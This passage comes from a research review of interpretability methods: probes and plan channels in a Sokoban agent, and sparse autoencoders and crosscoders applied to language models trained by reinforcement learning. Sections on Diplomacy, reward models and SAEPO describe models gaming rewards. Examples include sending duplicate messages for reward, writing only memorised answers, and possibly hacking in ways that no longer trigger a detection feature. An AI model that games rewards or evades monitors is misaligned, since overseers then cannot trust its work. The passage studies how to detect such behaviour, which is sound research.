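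The agent-direction probe is useful in some situations. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one box next to a target and two equally good routes for the agent to reach the pushing position. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. An edit along the agent-direction probe at the first step could make it commit to either route. In a similar level with two equally good routes for the box, the same probe had no effect, but the box-direction probe did.

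The researchers conclude that the network relies mainly on its plan for the boxes, and uses its plan for the agent's route when the box plan doesn't determine where the agent should walk. In most positions, the next box to be pushed determines where the agent should walk, so editing the agent's route in those positions creates a conflict with the unchanged box plan.

This also helps explain a result from Bush and colleagues that at first seems to contradict the table. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long path to its target. They edited the hidden state to make the agent choose the longer path. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of the levels about the agent's path, but only 56% to 81% of those about a box's path.

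In the first set, the box plan gives no reason other than length to prefer one path, so the agent's own route should matter most there. The two studies also used different agents and different edits, and Taufeeque and colleagues averaged over ordinary positions. How strongly a feature affects behaviour can depend on which situations the researcher includes.

Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer path, which makes this a closed-loop test. They also tried vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. These worked in 4% to 34% of levels on average, much less often than vectors from the trained probes. Success varied widely between the untrained vectors, so a single random vector would have been a poor control.

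The effects of an edit don't always last after the intervention stops. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed an indirect route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped, the agent switched to a simpler route because the network had kept recomputing its plan. They had to keep intervening to hold the agent to a bad plan.

### Seven features from a sparse autoencoder

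In the same paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. Each autoencoder took the 32 hidden-state values at one square as input, so each feature, like each channel, forms a map of the board. They used the top-k design and tried dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 features with 4 to 16 active at a time. They kept autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features they could interpret by eye.

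The paper describes seven last-layer features from a dictionary with eight features active per square. Four indicate the agent's next move. Of the other three, one marks targets, one marks boxes and targets that still need to be matched, and one marks targets that already have a box. For each feature, the researchers found a single channel that represented the same thing.

| Concept | Channel (F1) | Autoencoder feature (F1) | Linear probe (F1) |
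|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is up | 91.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| Next move is down | 88.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Next move is left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Next move is right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| Target | 97.8% | 98.0% | – |
| Unsolved box or target | 92.8% | 90.7% | – |
| Solved target | 93.0% | 91.6% | – |

On the four moves, the features scored an average of 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels. The probe could combine all the channels but did hardly better than the best single one. This is good evidence that the information lies along individual channels, because the probe should have gained more from combining them if the information were spread across many.

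The features did worse than the channels mainly because their recall was lower. When the "left" feature was active, the agent moved left 96.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the channel. But the feature was active on only 63.2% of left moves, compared with 84.6% for the channel. Other features may have covered some of the missed moves. The top-k rule could also be responsible, since it sets a feature to zero whenever eight others are stronger at that square. The F1 score for a single feature counts these cases as misses whatever the reason.

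The autoencoder did help the researchers, who noticed how directly the network represents its next move only after they had seen the features. It also gave separate features to two of the concepts that share a channel, which has positive values for unsolved boxes and targets and negative values for solved ones. This could help someone who would otherwise have looked only at the channel's highest values.

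Taufeeque and colleagues compared the features only by F1, however, which measures detection, and reported no intervention on any of them. Clamping the "left" feature and the corresponding channel by equal amounts would have shown which gives better control over the agent's moves. Given the probe results, guessing this from the F1 scores would be risky.

### Plans stored in channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and inspected all 96 channels in its three layers.

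| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will be pushed in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in two or more directions |
| Next move, local | 4 | The next move, shown at the agent's square |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The next move, shown across the whole board |
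| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

They call the first three groups path channels. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from that square. The active squares for all four directions together show the planned route. The maps are often shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to correct the shift before the labels made sense.

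Two boxes may have to pass through the same square at different times, the first moving right and the second moving down. The network handles this with short-term channels, which mostly cover the next 10 moves, and long-term channels, which mostly cover later moves. It keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel.

Weights copy the box plan from the box-movement channels to the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The local next-move channels then pick out the part of the plan at the agent's square, and the pooled channels spread that move across the board, where the final network uses it as input.

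### How a plan grows and shrinks

A convolutional layer computes each square's new value from the old values of nearby squares. The weights for this form a small grid called a kernel, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Leaving out the other parts of the layer, the rule for a "box right" channel along a row is roughly

new value at x = a × (old value at x − 1) + b × (old value at x + 1) + signal from the board at x

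where a and b are positive. The first term extends a plan forwards, in the direction of the push, and the second extends it backwards.

For example, in a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the board signal activates the channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, from which a push to the right would reach the target. After one update, squares 2 and 4 are active as well. After the next, the two ends meet at square 3, and the plan is complete. Bush and colleagues had already suspected from the probes' output that their agent searched from both ends in this way, and the kernels show how a network can do it.

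Other kernels let a plan turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so plans tend to continue straight until something blocks them. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the plan from spreading further.

The same kernels can also remove a plan. If a wall on square 4 makes the channel strongly negative there, the second term lowers the value at square 3, then at square 2, and so on back to the box. In one 20-by-20 level, a plan growing back from the target went up, turned and ran into a wall. The negative values spread back to the last junction, and the plan then grew along the other branch.

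To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive. The network then kept the blocked route, planning a path straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. The change stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other sources, such as competition between plans.

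When a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so soon only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between "box down" and "box right" left both plans active. The 2024 study did not find several plans held at once, or any mechanism that chose between them. A probe that gives one direction per square could easily have hidden the competing plans.

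### Interventions on the channels

The researchers first tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. At each step, they set the previous values of chosen channels to zero, then let the network recompute them from the current situation. Zeroing all 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random, so the number of channels zeroed doesn't fully explain the difference.

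The other channels still matter despite the 10.5% figure, because they include the next-move channels, through which the plan reaches the agent's actions. The network can recompute the next move at every step, so it loses little when the old value is removed. This ablation tests memory, so it can miss a feature that is essential to every action but stores nothing for later.

In a second test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to change the agent's next move, and counted how often any of the alternatives worked.

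| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, local | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The box-direction probe's 82.5% is higher than the 77.8% in the 2024 paper, while the agent-direction figure is the same in both papers. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes do worse than the channels because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is plausible for the agent's moves, where the channels did much better. For the boxes, the difference is under four points and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it doesn't show much.

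The agent-movement result is also less impressive than it looks, because an edit that made the agent pick one of its four moves at random would succeed at least once in three tries 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). A control with random directions would show how much of the 53.2% comes from disruption. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they didn't restrict their test to such moments.

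The channels at the top of the table score nearly perfectly because they directly specify the next move, much like the late activations in π0.5. The box-movement channels score lower but explain more of the agent's behaviour, since they show where the next move comes from.

A further experiment tested a prediction that nobody could have made from the labels. The agent normally prefers short routes. The kernels imply that a short route wins because its two ends meet sooner, rather than because the agent values it more. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, and left two squares missing from each. The agent took the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it took the shorter route. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least in that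 level, because the two explanations predict different behaviour.

### A level sixteen times the size

The account also suggested a way to fix the network. On boards much larger than the ones in training, plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the agent got stuck. For example, if each square passed on 90% of its value, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, so the signal would no longer fade. It also wouldn't grow without limit, because the network's hidden values can't exceed 1.

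Taufeeque and colleagues scaled the recurrent kernels in this way and replaced the final network, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with a linear readout. The agent then solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the blocked branch. It also solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, whereas the original network had failed beyond 15 by 15. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the plan caught in a loop at 1.4. The stronger weights that make good plans last longer apparently also make bad plans harder to remove.

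The repair supports the claim that fading plans caused the failures. It is less specific evidence for the path channels, because the researchers scaled the recurrent kernels of every channel. Scaling only the path channels' kernels didn't work as well.

### Four more networks and 21 unexplained channels

To check whether the mechanism was an accident of one training run, the researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves. They found 28 to 36 planning channels in each network and similar kernels for extending plans. Most of the networks also showed the pattern of competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones on the original network, with an F1 of 73.7%. The researchers compared channels and weights across the networks but did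 not repeat the ablations.

In the original network, the competition pattern was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. The earlier paper found that most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps. This timing is consistent with the mechanism producing the benefit, though many other things also change early in training.

Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another, then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change its choice of plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels may be involved. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these channels as not very useful, but they ablated them together with the next-move and entity channels, and only by removing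 what the channels stored from one step to the next.

### The features compared with the mechanism

In the 2025 account, the channels that matched the four move features in 2024 are the pooled next-move channels, the last stage before the final network. The other three features describe the current board. None of the seven autoencoder features represents the plan, even though the last layer has four box-movement channels, one for pushes up, one for left and two for right.

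Someone who had only these features could correctly say that the network detects targets and boxes and then chooses a move, but would miss the planning in between. The features fit their labels well, and clamping the move features might well have controlled the agent, so neither test would have revealed that omission.

The dictionary may still contain features for future pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues picked features by looking at their maps, and a feature for a push 15 moves later is hard to recognise on the current board. The concepts they scored didn't include future box movements. Because they released the autoencoders with the network, anyone could score every feature against the path channels, then ablate the best matches and see whether the plan disappears.

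Even a complete set of such features would not by itself have explained the agent's planning. The researchers worked out how plans grow by reading the weights between channels. Those weights form kernels that apply to every square of every level, whereas an attribution graph covers one input. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer provide no weights between their features, so one would still have to work out how the features at one step produce those at the next, through all the gates in between.

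### Networks whose own units are readable

An autoencoder is useful when a network's concepts don't line up with its units, and this network had several reasons to line them up. It computes each hidden value from quantities belonging to the same channel and square:

h = tanh(o) × tanh(c)

Here o is the input to a gate that controls how much the channel passes on, and c is the channel's memory. If "box right" and "box down" were spread over the same channels, one gate would affect both, so giving "box right" its own channel lets the network switch it on or off separately. The convolutional layout also keeps track of location, so the network doesn't need separate features for "push right at row 3" and "push right at row 4". That leaves few things to represent at each square, and 32 channels per layer may be enough for most of them.

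Still, only part of the network is readable. Of its 96 channels, 29 combine two or more directions and 21 have no label. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from 17 facts about the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined ones and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. They regard these as lower bounds, partly because the facts don't include plans that the network considered and rejected. But by this measure the combined channels are not much better understood than the unlabelled ones, and an autoencoder trained on all three layers together might help more there than it did for the next move.

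The CoinRun and maze agents also had readable channels. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes another small network that works by spreading values across a grid. The network marks a junction negative if every branch beyond it is negative, and positive if any branch is positive. All of these are convolutional networks playing on a grid or screen, where nearby squares usually matter most.

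A transformer's residual stream has no gates of this kind, and its design doesn't favour any particular set of axes. Dictionary features were easier to name than single units in Anthropic's small model and in OpenVLA, although some researchers argue that neurons in language models are more readable than such results suggest. The Sokoban result is a reason to score the raw units alongside the features, which takes little extra work, but it is not a reason to expect an autoencoder to fail on a residual stream.

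Even the choice of convolutional network may matter. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a larger one without memory, a ResNet, on the same levels. A box-direction probe reached an F1 of 84.5% using all the ResNet's layers together, but at most 63.9% using any single layer. The ResNet must recompute its plan at every move, and different layers seem to hold different parts of it. It would be a good place to try an autoencoder again, since we don't yet know whether its individual channels are as easy to read as those of DRC(3,3).

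## Training studies: features in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The Sokoban agent started with random weights, so everything it had learned came from training by reward. In a language model, a feature found after reward training may have existed before it, so researchers compare versions of the same model from before, during and after that training. They can't simply train a separate autoencoder on each version, because the numbering of features is arbitrary and each autoencoder may learn different directions.

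### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by sharing one dictionary across all versions of the model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems. Their main algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The update makes the rewarded answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of −0.25. An answer earned the reward only if it was correct and inside a fixed wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags.

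The researchers saved the model every 50 steps up to step 600, which gave 13 versions including the original. From each version they took activations at layer 27 of 28, at the last token of the prompt. They pooled these activations and trained one top-k autoencoder on them, with 12,288 features and 32 active at a time. Then they froze it and encoded every version's activations with it, so that a given feature has the same direction throughout. A feature's drift is

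drift = average strength in the last version − average strength in the original

Only about ten features changed much. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. The ones that weakened responded to objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. With separate dictionaries at five depths, the largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output.

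Formatting features were also among those that grew most in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The drifts of all features had an average rank correlation of 0.42 across four training algorithms, so the runs agreed only moderately. Du and colleagues report that about 86% of the growth happened within the first 50 steps, by the first saved checkpoint, although they call the change gradual.

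### How well the dictionary fits each version

If the autoencoder fitted the original model better than later versions, a feature could appear to fade only because the autoencoder had become worse at detecting it. The fit barely worsened, as the share of variance missing from the reconstructions rose from 52.1% to 53.9% over the run. A stable fit was likely, since the autoencoder was trained on pooled data from every version. An autoencoder trained only on the original model might fit later versions less well, and this result doesn't rule that out.

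The larger problem is that the dictionary missed over half the variance at every step, while Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed at most 35%. A change in the missing part wouldn't show up as drift in any feature, and the error could stay the same size while pointing in a completely different direction. The finding that training changed little therefore applies only to what the dictionary captures.

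Pooling also makes new features harder to detect. If each version contributes equally, a feature that exists only in the last version can appear in at most one thirteenth of the data, so the autoencoder may not learn a direction for it. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark to test whether reward training can create new features, but they report no results from it.

Another weakness of the labels is that the researchers trained the dictionary on the last token of each prompt but labelled its features using the tokens the model wrote afterwards. A low reconstruction error on those later tokens would make the labels more convincing.

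### Adding the changed features to the original model

To test whether the changed features cause the new behaviour, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations. Judging by the confidence intervals, they used 120 problems.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
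| Original, features added at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, features added at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At strength 10, the original model behaved much like the trained one. Random directions produced no such peak. Most of the gain came from putting answers in the required tags. The increase in correct answers was small, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. In one example, the original model worked out the right answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the tags.

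According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the training gain. The table shows more than 100% on all three measures, and the paper doesn't explain the lower figure. Steering also matched only a short training run with a small gain. When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, 40.8% of answers were correct, counting any format, and 98.3% had the wrapper.

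These results show that the features can produce the wrapper, but not that the trained model relies on them. Testing that would require ablating the features in the trained model and counting the missing wrappers. Du and colleagues ablated a set of formatting features, but the score they report, which changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, does not take the wrapper into account.

They also looked for features involved in the arithmetic itself. Ablating a small set of these in the trained model lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and from 20.8% to 11.7% on the harder MATH-500. Ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the features for arithmetic. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the paper elsewhere reports drops of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K. The ablations were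 inconclusive in the two larger models.

Setting the same features to a higher value in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, while reward training raised it by about 34. Similarly, subtracting the maze agent's cheese vector changed the agent's route, but adding it did nothing. Du and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in the original. A fixed increase may not reproduce this sustained activity.

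### Old abilities or new ones

Du and colleagues conclude that short reward training mainly brings out abilities the model already has. They took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, failed before training but solved afterward. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the untrained model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its individual answers were correct.

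Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached through reward training. On MATH-500, the examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well below the trained model's 61.4%. Prompting can therefore produce most of the improvement from training on easy problems but not on harder ones. The remaining gap could come from new abilities or from old ones that the examples failed to bring out, and features from a dictionary that misses half the variance aren't enough to tell which.

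### Crosscoders

A shared dictionary assumes that each concept keeps its direction. If training rotated the direction for "new step", the dictionary might show one feature fading and another growing. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced for comparing models in 2024, allows for such rotation. It reads the activations of two models on the same text and gives each feature one strength, f, but a separate direction in each model:

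x̂(before) = f₁d₁(before) + f₂d₂(before) + … + offset

x̂(after) = f₁d₁(after) + f₂d₂(after) + … + offset

If a feature's direction has length zero in the earlier model, the feature appears to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this sign is often false. They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using the standard crosscoder, whose loss includes a penalty for each feature of

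λ × f × (length of d(before) + length of d(after))

The penalty can shrink a direction to zero even when the earlier model represents the concept. Suppose f = 1, λ = 0.25, and the concept contributes 0.1 to the earlier model's activation. Including this contribution would remove a squared error of 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.025, so training leaves it out. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

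In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, which makes an old concept look new. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds λ × f × (1 + 1) to the loss. Two features, one for each model, add λ × f × 1 each, so the total doesn't favour the shared version.

To detect both problems, the researchers took each feature that seemed unique to the chat model and calculated the scaling factor for its direction that best fitted the original model's activations. They divided this by the scaling factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied the test separately to the reconstruction and the error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. By this test, most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features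 were not specific to the chat model.

A top-k crosscoder largely avoided the problem, because it has no penalty on length and because splitting a shared concept into two features uses up two of the limited places instead of one. Minder and colleagues found features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal. They added features to the original model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. Adding the top half of the 3,176 features that seemed most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed 6%.

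All the features together closed 78% of the gap over those tokens but only 59% over whole replies, where the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the features did. So even a correct list of new features can miss much of what training changed.

Minder and colleagues saw the same artefacts in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine. They also warn that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, which is the distinction that matters most for reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses crosscoders, but on models that learned to imitate a reasoning model's output, so any difference it finds came from imitation.

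### Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate, make alliances and betray one another over many turns. They recorded 6,400 episodes from two runs, one in which the model improved and one in which it didn't, and did most of their analysis on 900 episodes from the successful run.

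This study applied its sparse autoencoder to the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed transcripts of the agent's games, rather than to those of the agent itself, Qwen. Gemma's activations would have been the same if a person had written the messages. A feature such as "claims to be an emperor" therefore describes what the agent wrote, and clamping it would not change the agent's next move. Studying how the agent computes its moves would require recording Qwen's own activations during play.

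Such a description can still reveal how behaviour changes. Yan and colleagues used a dictionary with 262,000 features and looked for those whose activity on the agent's text rose or fell over the 25 training batches. A language model labelled the best candidates and rated how interesting they were. It then grouped features with similar labels into broader hypotheses, a step they call Meta-Autointerp. For instance, it combined features for empires, royal titles and Napoleon into the hypothesis that the agent, which played France, increasingly adopted an imperial persona. For comparison, other language models summarised the episodes and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

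Three developers of the training environment rated hypotheses without knowing their source. Language models then predicted which of two passages came later in training, with one passage taken from the first five batches and the other from the last five. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the models' accuracy.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Passed the judges' test |
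|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but these were of little use to the judges. A claim such as "makes peace offers before attacking" is hard to check in a 250-token passage, so the test favours features that show up in a few words.

The test is also easier than it sounds because, for a behaviour that supposedly increased, the researchers chose the later passage from places where the feature was active and the earlier one at random. Suppose the imperial persona appears in 5% of passages both early and late. The later passage would always contain it and the earlier one rarely would, so a judge who believed the hypothesis would be right about 97% of the time even though nothing had changed. When Yan and colleagues drew both passages at random, the average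 improvement for features fell only from 8 to 7 points, which is reassuring, but the 26 of 29 result comes from the easier version.

### People, prompts and a useless habit

In a second study, 32 volunteers did the same task. Volunteers who were told that the agent increasingly speaks of "my territory" and "your domain" were right every time, compared with 48% for people without a hypothesis. Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses raised accuracy, as did one of the six from summaries. The others lowered it. The hypothesis "uses foreign languages" lowered it by 28 percentage points, partly because several pairs contained no foreign language. The 277 answers were spread over 18 hypotheses and a comparison condition, so each result depends on about eight people who saw the hypothesis, and one different answer would change it by about 12 points.

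Yan and colleagues also added ten behaviours to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France, and its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition and a significant difference (t = 2.91, p = 0.006). But the published averages and spreads give t = 2.06 for ten games per condition, just short of the usual significance threshold. They give t = 2.91 for twenty, so either the reported number of games or the test is wrong.

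Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence for the features. The prompt also quoted three sample passages for each behaviour, taken from the training episodes, and two of the ten behaviours match hypotheses that came from the summaries. The agent may have benefited from the examples, the advice to take risks and attack Germany, or a more detailed prompt. Giving another agent the same number of randomly chosen passages from late in training would help separate these explanations.

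Two smaller findings are more convincing because one can check them in the transcripts. The successful and unsuccessful runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but a classifier using 20 features could distinguish them as early as batch 6. The classifier relied mostly on one feature, which responded to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learned this. Counting uses of the command would have distinguished the runs just as early, but the researchers first had to know that the command mattered.

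The other finding concerns reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The environment gave a reward of 0.02 for each message in certain phases, and the agent began to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward. A text search confirmed both behaviors. The researchers used the features to find a side effect they weren't looking for, but the features don't explain why the agent also began to duplicate entries that weren't rewarded.

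### Good reasoning, long answers and reward hacking

A more direct approach is to sort a model's outputs by reward and look for features that differ. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from a public collection produced by GRPO. The two groups have average rewards of 2.83 and 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 3. The paper uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. A check for repetition and stock refusals keeps plainly broken text out of the low-reward group.

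The groups still differ in length, with a median of 1,211 words for high-reward answers and 453 for low-reward ones. A feature for "the solution is finished" or "this is a long answer" could separate them very well even if it were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The paper's title refers to this problem. Comparing finished answers of equal length would reduce it, much as moving the coin separated it from the wall.

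*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses autoencoders to detect reward hacking while a model writes. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained an autoencoder for each monitored layer of each version, then a classifier that uses the features to estimate whether an answer involves hacking. They used separate data for the autoencoders, the classifier and the final evaluation, which prevents the simplest kind of overfitting.

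This model learned to hack by imitating examples, so its features may differ from those of a model that learned to exploit a loophole through reward. The classifier might also learn to recognise which of the two versions is running. A better test would use one model that hacks only some of the time.

Du and colleagues found a case that did arise from reward. In one long run, the model came to write only the tagged answer to its training problems, so its responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It had probably memorised many of the answers. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features remained stable. A monitor that tracked only those features would have missed the change.

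### What the reward model rewards

When no automatic check exists, a second network called a reward model often scores the answers. Several papers apply sparse autoencoders to reward models, including *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). If the score is a weighted sum of the last activations, the weights show how much each feature adds to it, as in the Ms. Pac-Man network. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function, splits the reward into contributions from individual features in this way, and then looks for features that raise the score without improving the answer. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) compares a reward model's features on normal reasoning steps and on steps that exploit the model's flaws, then corrects the score for the features that differ.

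Analysing a reward model's features can show that it favours, say, confident language, but not that the policy learned to aim for it. In CoinRun, the reward came only from the coin, and even a perfect explanation of that reward would not have predicted that agents would run past it.

### Features as a training signal

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses features to train a model instead of to explain it. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether it was a decisive step or a filler word. SAEPO adjusts that credit using a pretrained, frozen autoencoder.

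The model writes several answers to a question, and a checker marks each as right or wrong. For each token, the method compares the full list of feature strengths with those of the tokens in the other answers, giving most weight to the closest matches. This yields an average similarity to the right answers, s⁺, and to the wrong ones, s⁻. The token's score is

ρ × (s⁺ − s⁻)

where ρ is twice the size of the smaller group divided by the total number of answers. With two right answers and six wrong ones, ρ is 0.5, so a token with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.1. The method rescales this score and adds it to the token's usual credit.

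Zhao and colleagues report average gains of up to 6.63% on six maths benchmarks and 5.57% on two coding benchmarks, across three models. These gains aren't evidence that any particular feature label is correct, because the method compares whole lists of features and never uses their labels. Running the method on raw activations would show whether it needs an autoencoder.

Giving extra credit during training to tokens with certain features also weakens those features as evidence. If the features are for "checks the result", we would expect them to become stronger whether or not the model checks anything. Their growth under ordinary reward training, without that extra credit, would be evidence about what the model learned. Tan and colleagues' autoencoder had a similar problem, since they trained it partly to predict the moves they later used to assess it.

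A model might even learn phrases that activate the right features without doing the work. SAEPO has some protection against this, because once a phrase is as common in wrong answers as in right ones, s⁺ and s⁻ are about equal and the extra credit disappears, while the reward for a correct answer still applies. As training changes the model, the frozen dictionary may also describe it less well. Du and colleagues could include later versions of the model in their data, but SAEPO needs its dictionary before those versions exist.

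Ablation remains informative after such training. If a "checks the result" feature is active but does nothing, removing it shouldn't make the model miss more errors. A new dictionary, trained on the final model and kept out of the reward, would provide a second way to examine the model's features.

The risk is greater for a feature that detects reward hacking. If training penalises the feature, the model may stop hacking, or it may keep hacking in a way that no longer activates the feature. The feature would be inactive in both cases, so someone would have to check the model's work another way, such as by running its code on held-out tests.

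## Control experiments on the dictionaries themselves

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so some of what it finds may come from its random starting point, its size or its loss, which favours few active features, rather than from the network under study. Researchers who clamp a feature, or follow it through training, don't check for this. Almost all the control experiments that do check used language models, and nobody seems to have repeated most of them on an agent.

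### Untrained networks and random directions

One control is to train an autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. Anthropic's early test on a shuffled transformer was reassuring, but later experiments on larger transformers with random weights were less so. Some features of the trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the usual summary scores, such as the average quality of automatic labels, often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. One proposed explanation is that text is already a sparse mixture of many things, and a random network largely preserves that structure.

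The same could happen with a game, because an untrained convolutional network still responds differently to frames with and without a yellow coin. Its dictionary could therefore contain a correctly labeled "coin" feature, which would not be evidence of anything the agent learned. Ahmed and colleagues ran this control on a robot policy trained by imitation, and no feature names held for the untrained copy. Their naming rule was much stricter than an average label score, which may be why it distinguished the two networks. No such result seems to exist for an agent trained by reward.

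In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. For each baseline, they randomly set and froze either the feature directions or the pattern of when features are active, then trained the rest as usual.

| Test | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
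| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing what the model says by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial activations out of known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in these activations but recovered only 9% of the true features.

Trained features may still be meaningful when a partly frozen baseline scores nearly as well, because the part that isn't frozen learns from the network's real activations and can pick up real structure. But a score that random directions nearly match can't be evidence that the trained directions are the network's own. The closest test on an agent is MIND's comparison with random directions, though that baseline was easier to beat because it apparently had no trained part.

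### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a dictionary listed the network's own units, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. For one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

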